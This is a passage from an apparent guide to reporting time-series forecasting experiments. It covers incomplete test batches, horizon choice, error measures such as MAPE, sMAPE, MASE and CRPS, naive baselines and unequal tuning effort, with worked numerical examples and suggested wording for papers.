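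Qiu and colleagues write that discarding the windows in an incomplete final batch is inappropriate unless all methods use the same strategy. But models that share a strategy can still be scored on different windows, because teams often choose the batch size separately for each model or cut it when a large model runs out of memory. If every model uses a batch size of 512, the comparison between them is fair, but their results can't be compared with those of papers that scored the full period.

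The practice of discarding a small last batch began as a way to avoid a weighting error. *XCTFormer* (2026) explains that if software averages the errors within each batch and then averages those results, a small last batch gets too much weight. For PatchTST at a batch size of 32, the last 17 windows would count for 1.25 per cent of the score instead of 0.67 per cent, and the error would be about 0.426. Discarding them gives 0.414, and the correct figure is 0.420. Keeping the last batch and weighting each batch by its size solves the problem.

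The fault affects small datasets most. *SparseTSF* (2024) traces it to the code of Informer and reports that it substantially improved results on ETTh1 and ETTh2 at large batch sizes but mattered less elsewhere. ETTm2 has four times as many test rows as either of those datasets, so a batch size of 512 discards 433 of its 11,185 windows, or 4 per cent, instead of 20 per cent.

### Whether current code still discards it

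The main shared libraries now keep the last test batch, but some models' own code doesn't. *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* reports an audit of official code, checked in September 2026. It found that TSLib keeps the last test batch, while the code for the recent forecasting models FreTS, Amplifier, PITS, TimeKAN and xPatch discards it by default.

Elsewhere the default is usually safe. Nixtla documents that its forecasting library, NeuralForecast, keeps the incomplete batch by default. TFB's code leaves the choice to the calling program, though Qiu and colleagues kept every window in their experiments. In PyTorch Forecasting's *Source code for pytorch_forecasting.data._tslib_data_module*, the test loader also keeps the last batch, and the stride defaults to one step. That module, which carries a warning that it is experimental, has a worse problem. It splits datasets by series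 instead of by date, and if there is only one series, it uses the same windows for training, validation and testing.

Disclosure has improved too. *LightGTS* (2025) states that its experiments keep the last batch for all baselines, while *From Fixed Defaults to Calibrated Activation Policies for Long-Term Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) states that its loaders omit the final incomplete batch. Disclosing the omission is much better than silence, but a reader also needs the test batch size to work out what is missing. Scores from before the correction also remain in print, and a new paper that copies them into its table includes results from the shortened test period.

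### Justifying the horizon

EPIFORGE, the guideline for epidemic forecasts, recommends that authors describe the forecast horizon and justify its length. Pollett and colleagues explain that a badly chosen horizon can misrepresent a model's accuracy, and that forecasts may become unreliable beyond a certain lead time, which readers should know. They also recommend showing accuracy at increasing lead times, so that health officials can see whether a forecast is still useful as far ahead as they have to act.

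Deep-learning papers mostly use horizons of 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps, whatever the data. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto trace this habit to the Informer paper. TFB uses 24 to 60 steps for its shorter datasets, which include FRED-MD, a collection of US economic indicators. The table gives the shortest and longest horizons in TFB in clock time, and the number of non-overlapping windows that fit into each test period at the longest horizon.

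| Dataset | Time step | Shortest horizon | Longest horizon | Non-overlapping windows at the longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | 5 minutes | 8 hours | 2.5 days | 9 |
| Weather | 10 minutes | 16 hours | 5 days | 14 |
| ETTm1 | 15 minutes | 1 day | 7.5 days | 16 |
| ETTh1 | 1 hour | 4 days | 30 days | 4 |
| Exchange | 1 day | 96 days | 720 days | 2 |
| FRED-MD | 1 month | 2 years | 5 years | 2 |

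Probably few people, if any, need daily exchange rates for each of the next 720 days, and the test could barely measure the accuracy of such a forecast because it uses only two separate stretches of data. As with the look-back, the same number of steps covers very different lengths of time, even in ETTh1 and ETTm1, which contain data from the same transformer.

TFB's tests on single series use more sensible horizons. They follow the M4 competition, where the horizon depends on the time step: 48 hours for hourly data, 14 days for daily data, 13 weeks for weekly data and 18 months for monthly data. These horizons are still conventions, but each is a period someone might plan for.

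Fixed horizons make papers easier to compare, as Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto accept. An author can keep them for that reason, say so, and add the horizon that the intended use requires. Plotting the error at each lead time also helps readers find the error at the horizon that matters to them. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), which compares Google's pretrained model TimesFM-3 with classical methods on simulated series, uses a 12-step horizon in its main experiment. A supplementary experiment repeats the test at 48 steps and reports errors by block of lead times, to check whether the conclusions depend on the horizon.

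Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto also recommend looking at the error of each test window as well as the overall average. On ETTh2, a chart of PatchTST's error by forecast origin would have shown the difficult final weeks. The last 113 windows, 4 per cent of the total, account for 15 per cent of the squared error. A reader who saw that would also ask what happened to the electricity transformer in February 2018, and whether forecasters should expect it to happen again.

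### Wording for the horizon and test windows

For the town's supplier, a sufficient description might be:

"At noon each day we forecast hourly demand for the next day, because the supplier has to order its electricity by then. The last available value covers 11:00 to noon, so lead times run from 13 to 36 hours. The model outputs all 24 values at once. The forecast origins are noon on each day from 10 to 18 February 2024, after the validation data ends. This gives nine forecasts covering 216 hours, each scored once. We report the average error over the 24 hours and the error at each lead time."

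For a benchmark, authors mostly need to add the counts:

"We test on ETTh2, with targets from 24 October 2017 00:00 to 20 February 2018 23:00 (2,880 hours) and a stride of one hour. Look-back windows may reach into the validation period. At horizons of 96, 192, 336 and 720 hours, this gives 2,785, 2,689, 2,545 and 2,161 windows. We score every window, including those in the last incomplete batch, and weight them equally. We train a separate one-shot model for each horizon and report the error at each horizon and the average of the four. We chose these horizons only to allow comparison with earlier papers, and ran no others."

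The window count is the most useful number to report because anyone can check it against the formula. A paper that reports 2,528 windows at a horizon of 336 hours has dropped a batch, and one that reports 2,033 has placed the first 512-hour look-back inside the test period.

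## Error measures

An error measure is a rule for combining forecast errors into a single number. Two teams that score the same forecasts with different measures can report different results, and the choice of measure can change which model ranks first.

### Absolute and squared errors

For n scored values, with actual value $y_i$ and forecast $\hat{y}_i$, the three most common measures are the mean absolute error, the mean squared error and its root:

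$$
\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |y_i - \hat{y}_i|, \qquad
\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2, \qquad
\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\text{MSE}}
$$

Taking absolute values or squares stops errors in opposite directions from cancelling. The textbook chapter *Error measures* gives the example of two errors, 2 and −2, which sum to zero although the forecast missed both times. The RMSE is in the units of the data and ranks models as the MSE does if the root is taken after all averaging. If two test windows have squared errors of 1 and 9, the root of their average is 2.24, but the average of their roots is 2.

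Suppose a shop sells 1, 1, 1, 1 and 11 units of a product on five days, and two forecasters each give one number for every day:

| Forecast | MAE | MSE | RMSE | Forecast total (actual: 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 4.47 | 5 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 16 | 4 | 15 |

Of all constant forecasts, 1 has the lowest MAE because it is the median of the five outcomes. Raising it by 0.1 would move it closer to one outcome and further from the other four. The forecast of 3 has the lowest MSE because it is the mean. For any constant forecast x, the MSE is the variance of the outcomes plus the squared distance from x to their mean, here 16 + (3 − x)².

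When a future value is uncertain, forecasting the median of the possible outcomes minimizes the expected absolute error, and forecasting the mean minimizes the expected squared error. If the distribution of outcomes is symmetric, the median and the mean are equal and the choice of measure matters little. Sales, rainfall and network traffic usually have a few very high values, so the mean can be far above the median.

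Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, showed how badly this can mislead. He simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price that averaged about 1. A "statistician" knew the process behind the prices and forecast the true mean for each day. A "pessimist" forecast 0.05 every day and an "optimist" forecast 5. The table gives their average scores, with lower being better:

| Score | Statistician | Pessimist | Optimist |
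|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 5.07 | 7.61 | 22.73 |
| Absolute error | 0.97 | 0.96 | 4.35 |
| Absolute error ÷ actual value | 258,000 | 14,000 | 1,396,000 |
| Absolute error ÷ forecast | 0.97 | 19.24 | 0.87 |

The statistician ranks first only on squared error. The statistician could also have won on absolute error, with a score of 0.86, by forecasting the median, which was 0.455 times the mean. Gneiting concludes that evaluators must either announce the measure in advance or ask for a specific quantity, such as the mean, and then use a measure for which that quantity is optimal. Kolassa (2020) applied the argument to the M4 competition in *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*.

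Authors can break this rule without noticing, because training a neural network also minimises an error measure. Hewamalage and colleagues describe papers that compare models by MAE but train the new model on absolute errors and all its competitors on squared errors. The new model then forecasts medians and the others forecast means.

An illustrative results table in the paper by Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto compares three unnamed recent methods on ETTm1. Method A has the lowest MSE at all four horizons, but the highest MAE at three of them and a tie for the highest at the other. Method B has the lowest MAE at all four. One would expect this pattern if A had been trained on squared errors and B on absolute errors, though the table doesn't report which error measure each method was trained on.

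Some evidence suggests that mismatches matter less in practice. Hewamalage and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Koutsandreas and others, which found that with a large sample many measures agreed on the best methods, and that training on one measure and testing on another made little difference to accuracy. This is reassuring when the gap between methods is large and the series are well behaved, but less so when the data are skewed or the gap is as small as the 0.001 difference in MSE between method A and method B at the shortest horizon.

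### Percentage errors

The mean absolute percentage error divides each miss by the actual value:

$$
\text{MAPE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} 100\left|\frac{e_i}{y_i}\right|, \qquad e_i = y_i - \hat{y}_i
$$

Absolute percentage error is popular in business, where people like errors stated as percentages, such as "8 per cent off". In a 2007 survey that Gneiting cites, 44 per cent of respondents used it and 9 per cent used squared errors.

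The MAPE is infinite if any actual value is zero and very large if one is close to zero, yet Hewamalage and colleagues found papers that used it on series whose values lie between −1 and 1. The MAPE also makes no sense when the scale's zero is arbitrary. If the temperature is 1 °C and the forecast is 2 °C, the error is 100 per cent. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 33.8 and 35.6, and the error is 5 per cent.

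The MAPE also favours low forecasts. If the actual value is 100 and the forecast is 150, the error is 50 per cent, while if the actual value is 150 and the forecast is 100, the error is 33 per cent. A non-negative forecast can be at most 100 per cent too low, but it can be any percentage too high. In Gneiting's simulation, the best strategy under this measure was to forecast close to zero every day, which gave an average error of 100 per cent. The statistician's average error was 258,000 times the actual value, or nearly 26 million per cent.

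*Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) compares error measures on a typical skewed quantity, which follows a gamma distribution with a mean of 2. The best forecast is 2 under the MSE, 1.678 under the MAE and 0.693 under the MAPE. If sales followed this distribution, a model tuned to minimise the MAPE would forecast about a third of average sales.

Even specialists have confused the direction of this bias. Hyndman and Koehler (2006) wrote in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* that the MAPE penalises positive errors more heavily. Forecasters define an error as the actual value minus the forecast, so the heavier penalty falls on negative errors, where the forecast was too high. Rob Hyndman later corrected the mistake in *Errors on percentage errors*, a post on his blog Hyndsight.

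### Versions of sMAPE

The symmetric MAPE was meant to cure the bias by dividing by the average of the actual value and the forecast. The usual modern formula is

$$
\text{sMAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{i} \frac{|e_i|}{\left(|y_i| + |\hat{y}_i|\right)/2}, \qquad e_i = y_i - \hat{y}_i
$$

Hyndman's post traces several other versions. The table applies four of them to three single forecasts:

| Version | Actual 100, forecast 150 | Actual 0, forecast 5 | Actual 4, forecast −10 |
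|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong (1985) and the paper on the M3 competition (2000) | 40 | 200 | −467 |
| Makridakis (1993) | 40 | 200 | 467 |
| Flores (1986), half of Armstrong's | 20 | 100 | −233 |
| Chen and Yang (2004), without the factor of 100 | 0.4 | 2 | 2 |

The first two versions differ from the modern formula in the denominator, where Armstrong takes no absolute values and Makridakis takes the absolute value of the sum. All three formulas give the same result when all values are positive, but some forecasts in the M3 competition were negative. Hyndman could not reproduce the published M3 results with any of the definitions. The *SMAPE* page of the software library permetrics lists four variants, so naming the library doesn't identify which formula was used.

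The third column shows a fault in all versions. If the actual value is zero, any positive forecast gets the maximum score, whether it is 0.001 or 1,000. In the earlier series with 80 empty steps and 20 steps of 50, a constant forecast of 50 scores 160 under the modern formula. A constant forecast of 0 scores 40 if the software counts zero divided by zero as no error, and 200 if it skips those steps. Kolassa (2026), in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error*, notes that on sufficiently sparse series the measure favours a forecast of zero, which is typically useless, and concludes that the measure is "either unnecessary or dangerous".

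sMAPE is not symmetric in the ordinary sense. If the actual value is 100, forecasts of 90 and 110 both have a MAPE of 10 per cent, but their sMAPE scores are 10.5 and 9.5. A modified version, msMAPE, keeps the denominator from falling below a small constant, 0.6 by default, to avoid division by values near zero. That constant is in the units of the data, so converting megawatts to kilowatts changes the score.

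### Scaled errors and R²

Hyndman and Koehler showed that these problems affect ordinary data. They tried to score four simple methods on three real series: monthly returns on Disney shares, monthly sales of a lubricant, and one series from the M3 competition. Most of the measures then in use gave infinite or undefined values somewhere, because the series contained zeros or repeated the same value twice in a row. They proposed the mean absolute scaled error, which divides the MAE by the average error of a naive forecast on the training data:

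$$
\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |y_i - \hat{y}_i|}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T} |y_t - y_{t-m}|}
$$

Here T is the number of training values and m is the lag of the naive forecast. Hyndman and Koehler used m = 1, so the forecast repeats the last value. For seasonal data, many forecasters use the *seasonal naive* forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier. Deep and Shallow's blog post *Forecast Error Measures* (2020) describes both as common reference forecasts.

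A model's MASE can look poor or good depending on the choice of m. Suppose the town's demand differs on average by 3 megawatts from the previous hour, by 5 from the same hour the day before, and by 4 from the same hour a week before. A model with an MAE of 3.6 megawatts then has a MASE of 1.20 with m = 1, 0.72 with m = 24 and 0.90 with m = 168.

The numerator and denominator of MASE may cover different horizons, so the naive forecast does not always score 1, although people often read a MASE below 1 as "better than the naive forecast". With m = 1, the denominator measures errors one step ahead on the training data, while the numerator may cover forecasts up to 24 steps ahead on the test data. On a random walk with normally distributed steps, no forecast can improve on repeating the last value, yet that forecast has a MASE of about 3.4 when averaged over 24 lead times.

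The denominator also depends on where the training data start and end, so two papers with different splits get different scores from identical forecasts. If a factory opens just before the test period and doubles the hourly swings in demand, the denominator still reflects the smaller, earlier swings, which makes every model look worse. If the training series is constant, the denominator is zero.

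The MASE is an MAE divided by a constant, so on each series the median is again the best forecast. On the sparse series above, a constant forecast of 0 has an MAE of 10, while forecasting the mean, 10, has an MAE of 16. But forecasting the mean has the lower MSE, 400 against 500. The RMSSE is a better choice for such series. It divides the MSE by that of the naive forecast and takes the square root. In favour of the MASE, Franses (2015) shows in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error* that it fits the standard statistical tests of equal forecast accuracy, while various other measures do not.

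The coefficient of determination, R², compares the squared errors with the spread of the actual values around their mean $\bar{y}$:

$$
R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}}{\sigma_y^2}, \qquad \sigma_y^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} (y_i - \bar{y})^2
$$

Hewamalage and colleagues warn that R² can be nearly perfect on a random walk. If the hourly steps have a standard deviation of 1, a model that forecasts one hour ahead by repeating the last value has an MSE of 1. Over 240 hours, the walk's values have an average variance of 40, so R² is about 0.975. Over 2,400 hours, the variance is 400 and R² rises to about 0.998, only because the test period is longer.

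Some papers report the root relative squared error (RSE), which is the square root of 1 − R², or the correlation between forecasts and actual values, often labelled CORR. Correlation does not measure bias, so a model that always forecasts twice the true demand has a perfect correlation of 1.

### Scores on standardised data

Many deep-learning papers compute the MSE and MAE before converting the forecasts back to their original units. Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *ProbTS*, a benchmark for forecasts of single values and of whole distributions, found this in the original papers of several models that they tested. For one series with a training standard deviation of s, the conversion works as in the earlier example of the town's demand:

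$$
\text{MSE}_{\text{original}} = s^2 \cdot \text{MSE}_{\text{standardised}}, \qquad
\text{MAE}_{\text{original}} = s \cdot \text{MAE}_{\text{standardised}}
$$

A reader can't convert a score on standardized data to the original units without the standard deviation used for scaling. For the usual average over ETTh1's seven variables, the reader needs both the standard deviation and the error for each variable.

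Standardised scores also depend on how much the series varies in the training period compared with the test period. In ETTh1, the oil temperature's standard deviation is 9.18 in the usual training rows but only 3.15 in the test rows. Forecasting the test-period average for every hour would therefore give a standardised MSE of (3.15/9.18)² = 0.118. The R² of that forecast on the test data is exactly 0, although the MSE could easily be misread as meaning that it explains 88 per cent of the variation.

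Standardising can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a factory's demand has a standard deviation of 100 megawatts and a school's has one of 1 megawatt. Model A has an average error of 10 megawatts for the factory and 0.5 for the school, and model B has 12 and 0.1. Averaged over the two series, A has the lower error in megawatts (5.25 against 6.05), but B has the lower error on standardised data (0.11 against 0.30). An operator who has to balance the grid needs the comparison in megawatts, while a researcher who wants every series to influence the result may prefer the standardised one.

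Normalised deviation (ND) is the total absolute error divided by the total of the actual values. It has no units and needs no scaler, but series with large values dominate it. "Normalised MAE" is a vaguer label, since authors may divide the MAE by the mean, the range or the standard deviation.

### Scores for probabilistic forecasts

A probabilistic forecast gives a range of possible outcomes with their probabilities. One common form is a set of quantiles. The 0.9 quantile of tomorrow's noon demand is the level that demand should stay below nine times out of ten. The *quantile loss*, also called pinball loss, scores a forecast q of the τ quantile against the actual value y:

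$$
\rho_\tau(y, q) =
\begin{cases}
\tau\,(y - q) & y > q \\
(1-\tau)\,(q - y) & y \le q
\end{cases}
$$

At τ = 0.9, each megawatt by which demand exceeds the forecast adds 0.9 to the loss, and each megawatt by which it falls short adds 0.1. At τ = 0.5, the loss is half the absolute error, which is consistent with the median being the best forecast under the MAE. Some papers double the loss so that the two match exactly, which is another factor of two that readers can't identify from the name.

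The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) assesses the whole distribution. If F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most x, then

$$
\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(x) - \mathbb{1}\{x \ge y\}\big)^2\,dx = 2\int_0^1 \rho_\tau(y, q_\tau)\,d\tau
$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}\{x \ge y\}$ is 1 if x is at least y and 0 otherwise, and $q_\tau$ is the forecast's τ quantile. Suppose a forecast gives demand of 60 and 70 megawatts a probability of one half each, and demand turns out to be 60. The difference inside the brackets is −0.5 between 60 and 70 and zero elsewhere, so the CRPS is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. A plain forecast of 65 has a CRPS of 5, the same as its absolute error. This makes it possible to compare probabilistic and single-value forecasts on one scale. On average, a forecaster gets the lowest CRPS by stating the true distribution.

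Few papers can compute the integral exactly, and their approximations give different numbers. Many average the quantile loss over nine quantiles, from 0.1 to 0.9, which leave out the lowest and highest tenths of the distribution. If the loss also omits the factor of 2, the forecast of 65 above would score 2.5 instead of 5. Other papers draw random samples from the model. The standard formula for samples gives a score that is too high on average. With ten draws, the 60-or-70 forecast would score about 2.75 instead of 2.5.

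CRPS-sum scores only the forecast of the total across all series. Zhang and colleagues report that some papers on probabilistic models mainly publish this score. It can hide large errors, because a forecast that is 5 megawatts too high for one district and 5 too low for another is perfect for the total.

*Interval coverage* is the share of actual values that fall inside the forecast interval from $l_i$ to $u_i$:

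$$
\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{l_i \le y_i \le u_i\}
$$

An 80 per cent interval should have coverage close to 0.8, but a useless forecast can achieve this too. A model could give an interval of 0 to 1,000 megawatts for eight hours out of ten and an absurdly narrow one for the other two. Authors therefore need to report the average width beside the coverage, or use the *interval score*, which adds a penalty for each miss to the width:

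$$
\text{IS}_\alpha = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l - y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y - u,\,0)
$$

For an 80 per cent interval α is 0.2, so each megawatt outside the interval costs as much as ten megawatts of width.

Coverage is also a noisy measure on a short test. If the 240 hours of the town's test were independent, the standard error of an 80 per cent coverage would be 2.6 percentage points. If the hours of each day tended to fall inside or outside their intervals together, it would be closer to 13 points, because the test covers only ten days. A report should also state whether "80 per cent" applies to each hour or to a whole day. If each hour's interval holds with a probability of 0.8 and the hours are independent, the chance that all 24 hold on the same day is about 0.5 per cent.

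A published software function can show which formula the authors used. *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasters with sktime and tsbootstrap* describes an open library in which a benchmark's code specifies the CRPS, the forecasting models and the test windows, so another team with the same version of the library can rerun exactly the same calculation.

### When MSE and MAE become the goal

Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto argue that lower average MSE and MAE are now treated as progress in themselves, rather than as evidence of it. They ask what has improved when a model lowers the MSE by 0.003. On ETTm1 in their illustrative table, that is the difference between 0.355 and 0.352, which reduces the root mean squared error by 0.4 per cent. They want papers to also show whether forecasts preserve the structure of a series, such as its trend and seasonal pattern, and whether they help someone make a decision.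 As an example of usefulness for decisions, they cite the moving averages that financial traders use, which were not designed to minimise forecasting error but may still guide profitable trades.

The argument about decisions is strong, because an averaged squared error doesn't reflect the consequences of a mistake. The argument about structure is weaker. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto worry that pointwise errors reward models for matching noise, which reduces forecasting to curve fitting, but no model can match the noise in data from after the forecast origin. If demand is a predictable pattern plus random noise with a variance of 1, forecasting the pattern alone gives an expected MSE of 1, while adding independent noise of the same variance to the forecast raises it to 2.

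A measure of how well forecasts reproduce the fluctuations of a series can rank a worse forecast above a better one. Hewamalage and colleagues show that the best forecast of a random walk from a fixed origin is a flat line, which looks nothing like the data. In one of their examples, the flat line had an RMSE of 3.04, against 35.22 for a neural network. A measure based on fluctuations would give the flat line a poor score.

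Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto propose adding further diagnostics beside the averages, not abandoning the common measures. If every paper chose its own measure, readers could compare almost no results across papers, and authors could pick the measure on which their model performed best.

If papers published their forecasts, researchers could more often use a better error measure and still compare their results with earlier work. Hyndman argues that the only real advantage of sMAPE is that it allows comparison with the published M3 results. But the M3 forecasts are all available in a software package, so anyone can score both them and a new method with a better measure.

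### Choosing the measure from the decision

When authors introduce a general-purpose model and test it on many datasets, the forecasts don't serve a single decision, so common error measures are reasonable if the authors state whether the model is meant to forecast the mean or the median. Authors who claim that their forecasts are useful for a particular task should choose a measure that reflects the consequences of errors in that task, because those consequences determine which forecast is best.

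Suppose each megawatt-hour that the town's supplier fails to order costs 4 euros extra, and each one it orders needlessly costs 1 euro. Ordering one more saves 4 euros if demand turns out higher and wastes 1 euro if it doesn't. The expected saving equals the expected waste when the probability of higher demand is one fifth, so the supplier should order the 0.8 quantile. The quantile loss at 0.8 is then proportional to the supplier's extra cost. The MAE and MSE would both favour forecasts that lead the supplier to order too little.

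Forecasts that will be added up need to be means. The 2022 commentary on hierarchical forecasts shows this with two independent products that each follow the gamma distribution above. The MSE-optimal forecasts are 2 for each product and 4 for the total. The MAPE-optimal forecasts are 0.693 for each product, which sum to 1.386, but the MAPE-optimal forecast for the total is 2.674. If a company forecasts each shop and the whole chain under the MAPE, the shop forecasts therefore won't add up to the chain forecast, even with a better model.

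Forecasters disagree about whether to score one set of forecasts with several measures. Hewamalage and colleagues describe one camp that objects because a single number can't be the best estimate of both the mean and the median. They also describe studies that use many measures to check that a forecast does not fail badly on any of them. Authors can accommodate both positions by naming one main measure before the test, training all the models for it, and presenting the others as checks. If a model produces a full distribution, they can score its median with the MAE and its mean with the MSE.

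### Wording for error measures

For the town's supplier, with invented costs, a sufficient description might be:

We score 216 hourly forecasts in megawatts. Our main measure is the quantile loss at 0.8, without doubling, because a shortage costs the supplier four times as much as a surplus. We trained every model on this loss. As checks, we report the RMSE of each model's mean forecast, with the root taken after averaging over all hours, and the coverage and average width of the 80 per cent interval for each hour. The MASE uses the median forecast and a scale of 4.0 megawatts, which is the average absolute difference, from 1 January to 4 February, between demand and its value 168 hours earlier.

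A paper on standard benchmarks mostly needs to make its scores convertible:

We report MSE and MAE on data standardised with each variable's mean and standard deviation over the first 8,640 rows. The file scalers.csv lists these constants, and the appendix gives the errors for each variable in its original units. We trained all models, including the baselines, on squared error. We publish every forecast so others can compute any other measure.

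Authors who still use sMAPE should print the formula, state its maximum and say what happens when both the forecast and the actual value are zero. Authors who report the CRPS should give the quantile levels or the number of samples, and say whether they doubled the quantile loss and whether they scored each series or only their sum.

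## Baselines, tuning, averaging and significance tests

Readers can learn little from an error of 0.35, even in a well-defined measure, unless they know what other methods scored on the same task, how much work went into those methods, and whether the difference in scores is larger than chance would produce.

### Naive and seasonal naive forecasts

For a season of m steps, one formula covers both the naive forecast, which repeats the last value, and the seasonal naive forecast:

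$$
\hat{y}_{t+h} = y_{t+h-m\lceil h/m \rceil}
$$

The brackets mean rounding up, and m = 1 gives the naive forecast. At the end of Friday 9 February, the naive forecast for every hour of the town's Saturday is the demand in Friday's last hour. The seasonal naive forecast copies Friday hour by hour if m = 24, and the previous Saturday if m = 168. None of these forecasts needs training, so including them takes almost no effort.

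A paper that leaves out naive baselines can hide a model's complete failure. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) makes this point about the S&P 500, an index of US share prices. Suppose the index is near 6,000 and typically moves 1 per cent a day. A neural network with a root mean squared error of 60 points seems accurate, but repeating yesterday's closing value does equally well.

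Among the standard datasets, the need for a last-value baseline is clearest in Exchange, which contains daily currency rates. *Time series benchmarks are broken* (2024), a blog post, plots the yen–dollar rate beside a simulated random walk, and the two look almost alike. If exchange rates are close to random walks, a model that sees only past rates can hardly improve on forecasting the last value. The post names three well-known models, UniTS, iTransformer and Autoformer, whose papers omit this baseline.

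*How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* reports the missing scores. The table lists them beside the scores of Brigato and colleagues' tuned models. The comparison assumes that both studies used the usual split and scaling.

| Mean squared error on Exchange | 96 days ahead | 720 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Last value | 0.081 | 0.810 |
| Plain linear model | 0.084 | 0.916 |
| DLinear | 0.096 | 0.568 |
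| iTransformer | 0.093 | 1.639 |
| PatchTST | 0.095 | 1.515 |
| TimeXer | 0.095 | 1.463 |
| TimeMixer | 0.107 | 5.065 |

The last-value forecast beat every model at 96 days and all but DLinear at 720. DLinear's 720-day score of 0.568 is doubtful because it may belong to the 336-day horizon, for which the published table lists 2.210. Without the last-value forecast in the top row, TimeXer would appear to win narrowly, with an average of 0.697 over the four horizons against 0.700 for iTransformer.

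Researchers have also used the Exchange dataset to argue about whether linear models or Transformers suit data without clear patterns. Brigato and colleagues answer one such claim by noting that PatchTST beat DLinear on this dataset. At the 96-day horizon, PatchTST scored 0.0953 and DLinear 0.0963, both worse than repeating the last value.

The same baseline can also show that a model has learned something. At a 96-hour horizon on ETTh1, the seasonal naive forecast had an error of 0.512, compared with 0.371 for a linear model with only 120 weights.

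Authors also have to state the season length, m. *IND-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for industrial data, found that the naive forecast's scaled error was 22 per cent higher than the seasonal naive forecast's across nine sources. But it sets m = 1 for daily electricity data, which makes the two forecasts identical. A seasonal naive forecast with m = 7 would capture the weekly cycle and probably be harder to beat.

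### Strong methods that papers leave out

In 2024, Qiu and colleagues showed that authors had been too quick to dismiss older methods. They tested ordinary linear regression and vector autoregression (VAR), which forecasts each variable as a weighted sum of past values of all the variables, against four newer models: PatchTST, FEDformer, Crossformer and NLinear, a simple linear network.

| Error | VAR | Linear regression | Best of the four newer models |
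|---|---|---|---|
| NASDAQ (shares) | 0.462 | 0.616 | 0.522 (NLinear) |
| Wind (energy) | 0.620 | 0.583 | 0.590 (Crossformer) |
| ILI (influenza) | 1.012 | 4.856 | 0.835 (PatchTST) |

VAR won clearly on NASDAQ, and linear regression won narrowly on Wind but performed badly on ILI. The papers that introduced PatchTST, FEDformer and Crossformer included neither method.

Later work has mostly strengthened the case for including simple methods. *SynForecast* (2026) compares statistical methods with neural networks at five time steps, each with a short and a long history. A statistical method had the lowest error in nine of the ten cases. Exponential smoothing with an automatically chosen form was best in seven, and the seasonal naive forecast was best in two. *ReNF* (ICML 2026) reports that a plain neural network beat recent complex models on nearly all the usual benchmarks.

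However, simple methods are not always best. *An Open Benchmark for Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Methods across Financial Markets* (2026) reports that about a dozen methods all failed to forecast asset returns to any useful degree. On bank indicators and basis spreads (the price gaps between closely related contracts), machine-learning and hybrid methods did better.

Authors also leave out strong recent competitors. The neural network N-BEATS ranked in the top three of the TSLib comparison, but Brigato and colleagues found that the papers introducing the leading models generally omitted it. The TimeXer paper did not include TimeMixer, although TimeMixer was available. Omitting a strong competitor weakens a claim to be the best, so authors should explain any obvious absence.

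### Tuning effort

A baseline can appear in the table and still not get a fair test. Brigato and colleagues collected published scores for DLinear on the Weather dataset at a horizon of 96 steps and added their own:

| Mean squared error of DLinear | Shared settings | Tuned for DLinear |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier papers | 0.195–0.196 | 0.176 |
| Brigato and colleagues | 0.198 | 0.168 |

In one set of experiments, tuning lowered DLinear's error by 15 per cent. The untuned model used shared settings, including a look-back of 96 steps, although the DLinear paper had warned that the model underfits below 336. On the same task, a tuned iTransformer had an error of 0.164, which is 17 per cent lower than the untuned DLinear's but only 2 per cent lower than the tuned DLinear's.

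Tuning can also reverse a ranking. With shared settings, TSLib's average errors were 0.342 for iTransformer, 0.371 for N-BEATS and 0.373 for PatchTST. With tuning, PatchTST led with 0.305, followed by N-BEATS with 0.313 and iTransformer with 0.317.

Many authors copy baseline scores from earlier papers instead of running the models again. This saves computing time, and the inventors of a model may have tuned it better than a newcomer would. But a copied score reflects the conditions of the original experiment. If a new paper compares its own tuned score of 0.170 with a copied baseline score of 0.196, the 13 per cent gap may come from the architecture, the tuning, the look-back or a discarded last batch. If the copied score were 0.168 instead, the new model would look slightly worse than the baseline. Authors who copy scores should mark each one, name its source, and check that the split,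 look-back, horizon and scored windows match their own.

Giving every model the same number of tuning trials doesn't make the tuning equal. Brigato and colleagues allowed 40 trials per search. Their appendix lists four look-backs, four learning rates, four numbers of layers and six model sizes, which makes 384 combinations for most networks. DLinear has no layer count or model size to choose, so it has only 16. Forty trials can cover all of DLinear's combinations but at most about a tenth of PatchTST's. Giving every model the same computing time instead would favour small models even more. No rule is neutral, so readers need to know both the number of trials and the options searched.

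The reported search options also have to be exact. Brigato and colleagues' main text gives maximums of 512 look-back steps, a learning rate of 0.1 and five layers, but their appendix gives 720, 0.01 and four. Another team would therefore not know which search to repeat.

Training time is part of the budget too. In *SynForecast*, a neural network called NHITS did worse than the seasonal naive forecast on hourly data after 300 training steps. After 1,000 steps, its scaled error was 1.192, close to the naive forecast's 1.188. Many such gaps may therefore reflect the training budget more than the model.

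A tuning statement should list every setting the authors searched and the values they tried. It should also give the number of trials for each model, dataset and horizon, the search method, the maximum training length, any rule for stopping weak trials early, and the data used to choose the final settings. Brigato and colleagues write that TFB tried up to eight sets of settings and that "the best result is selected", which doesn't specify whether the selection was based on validation or test error.

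### Random seeds and failed runs

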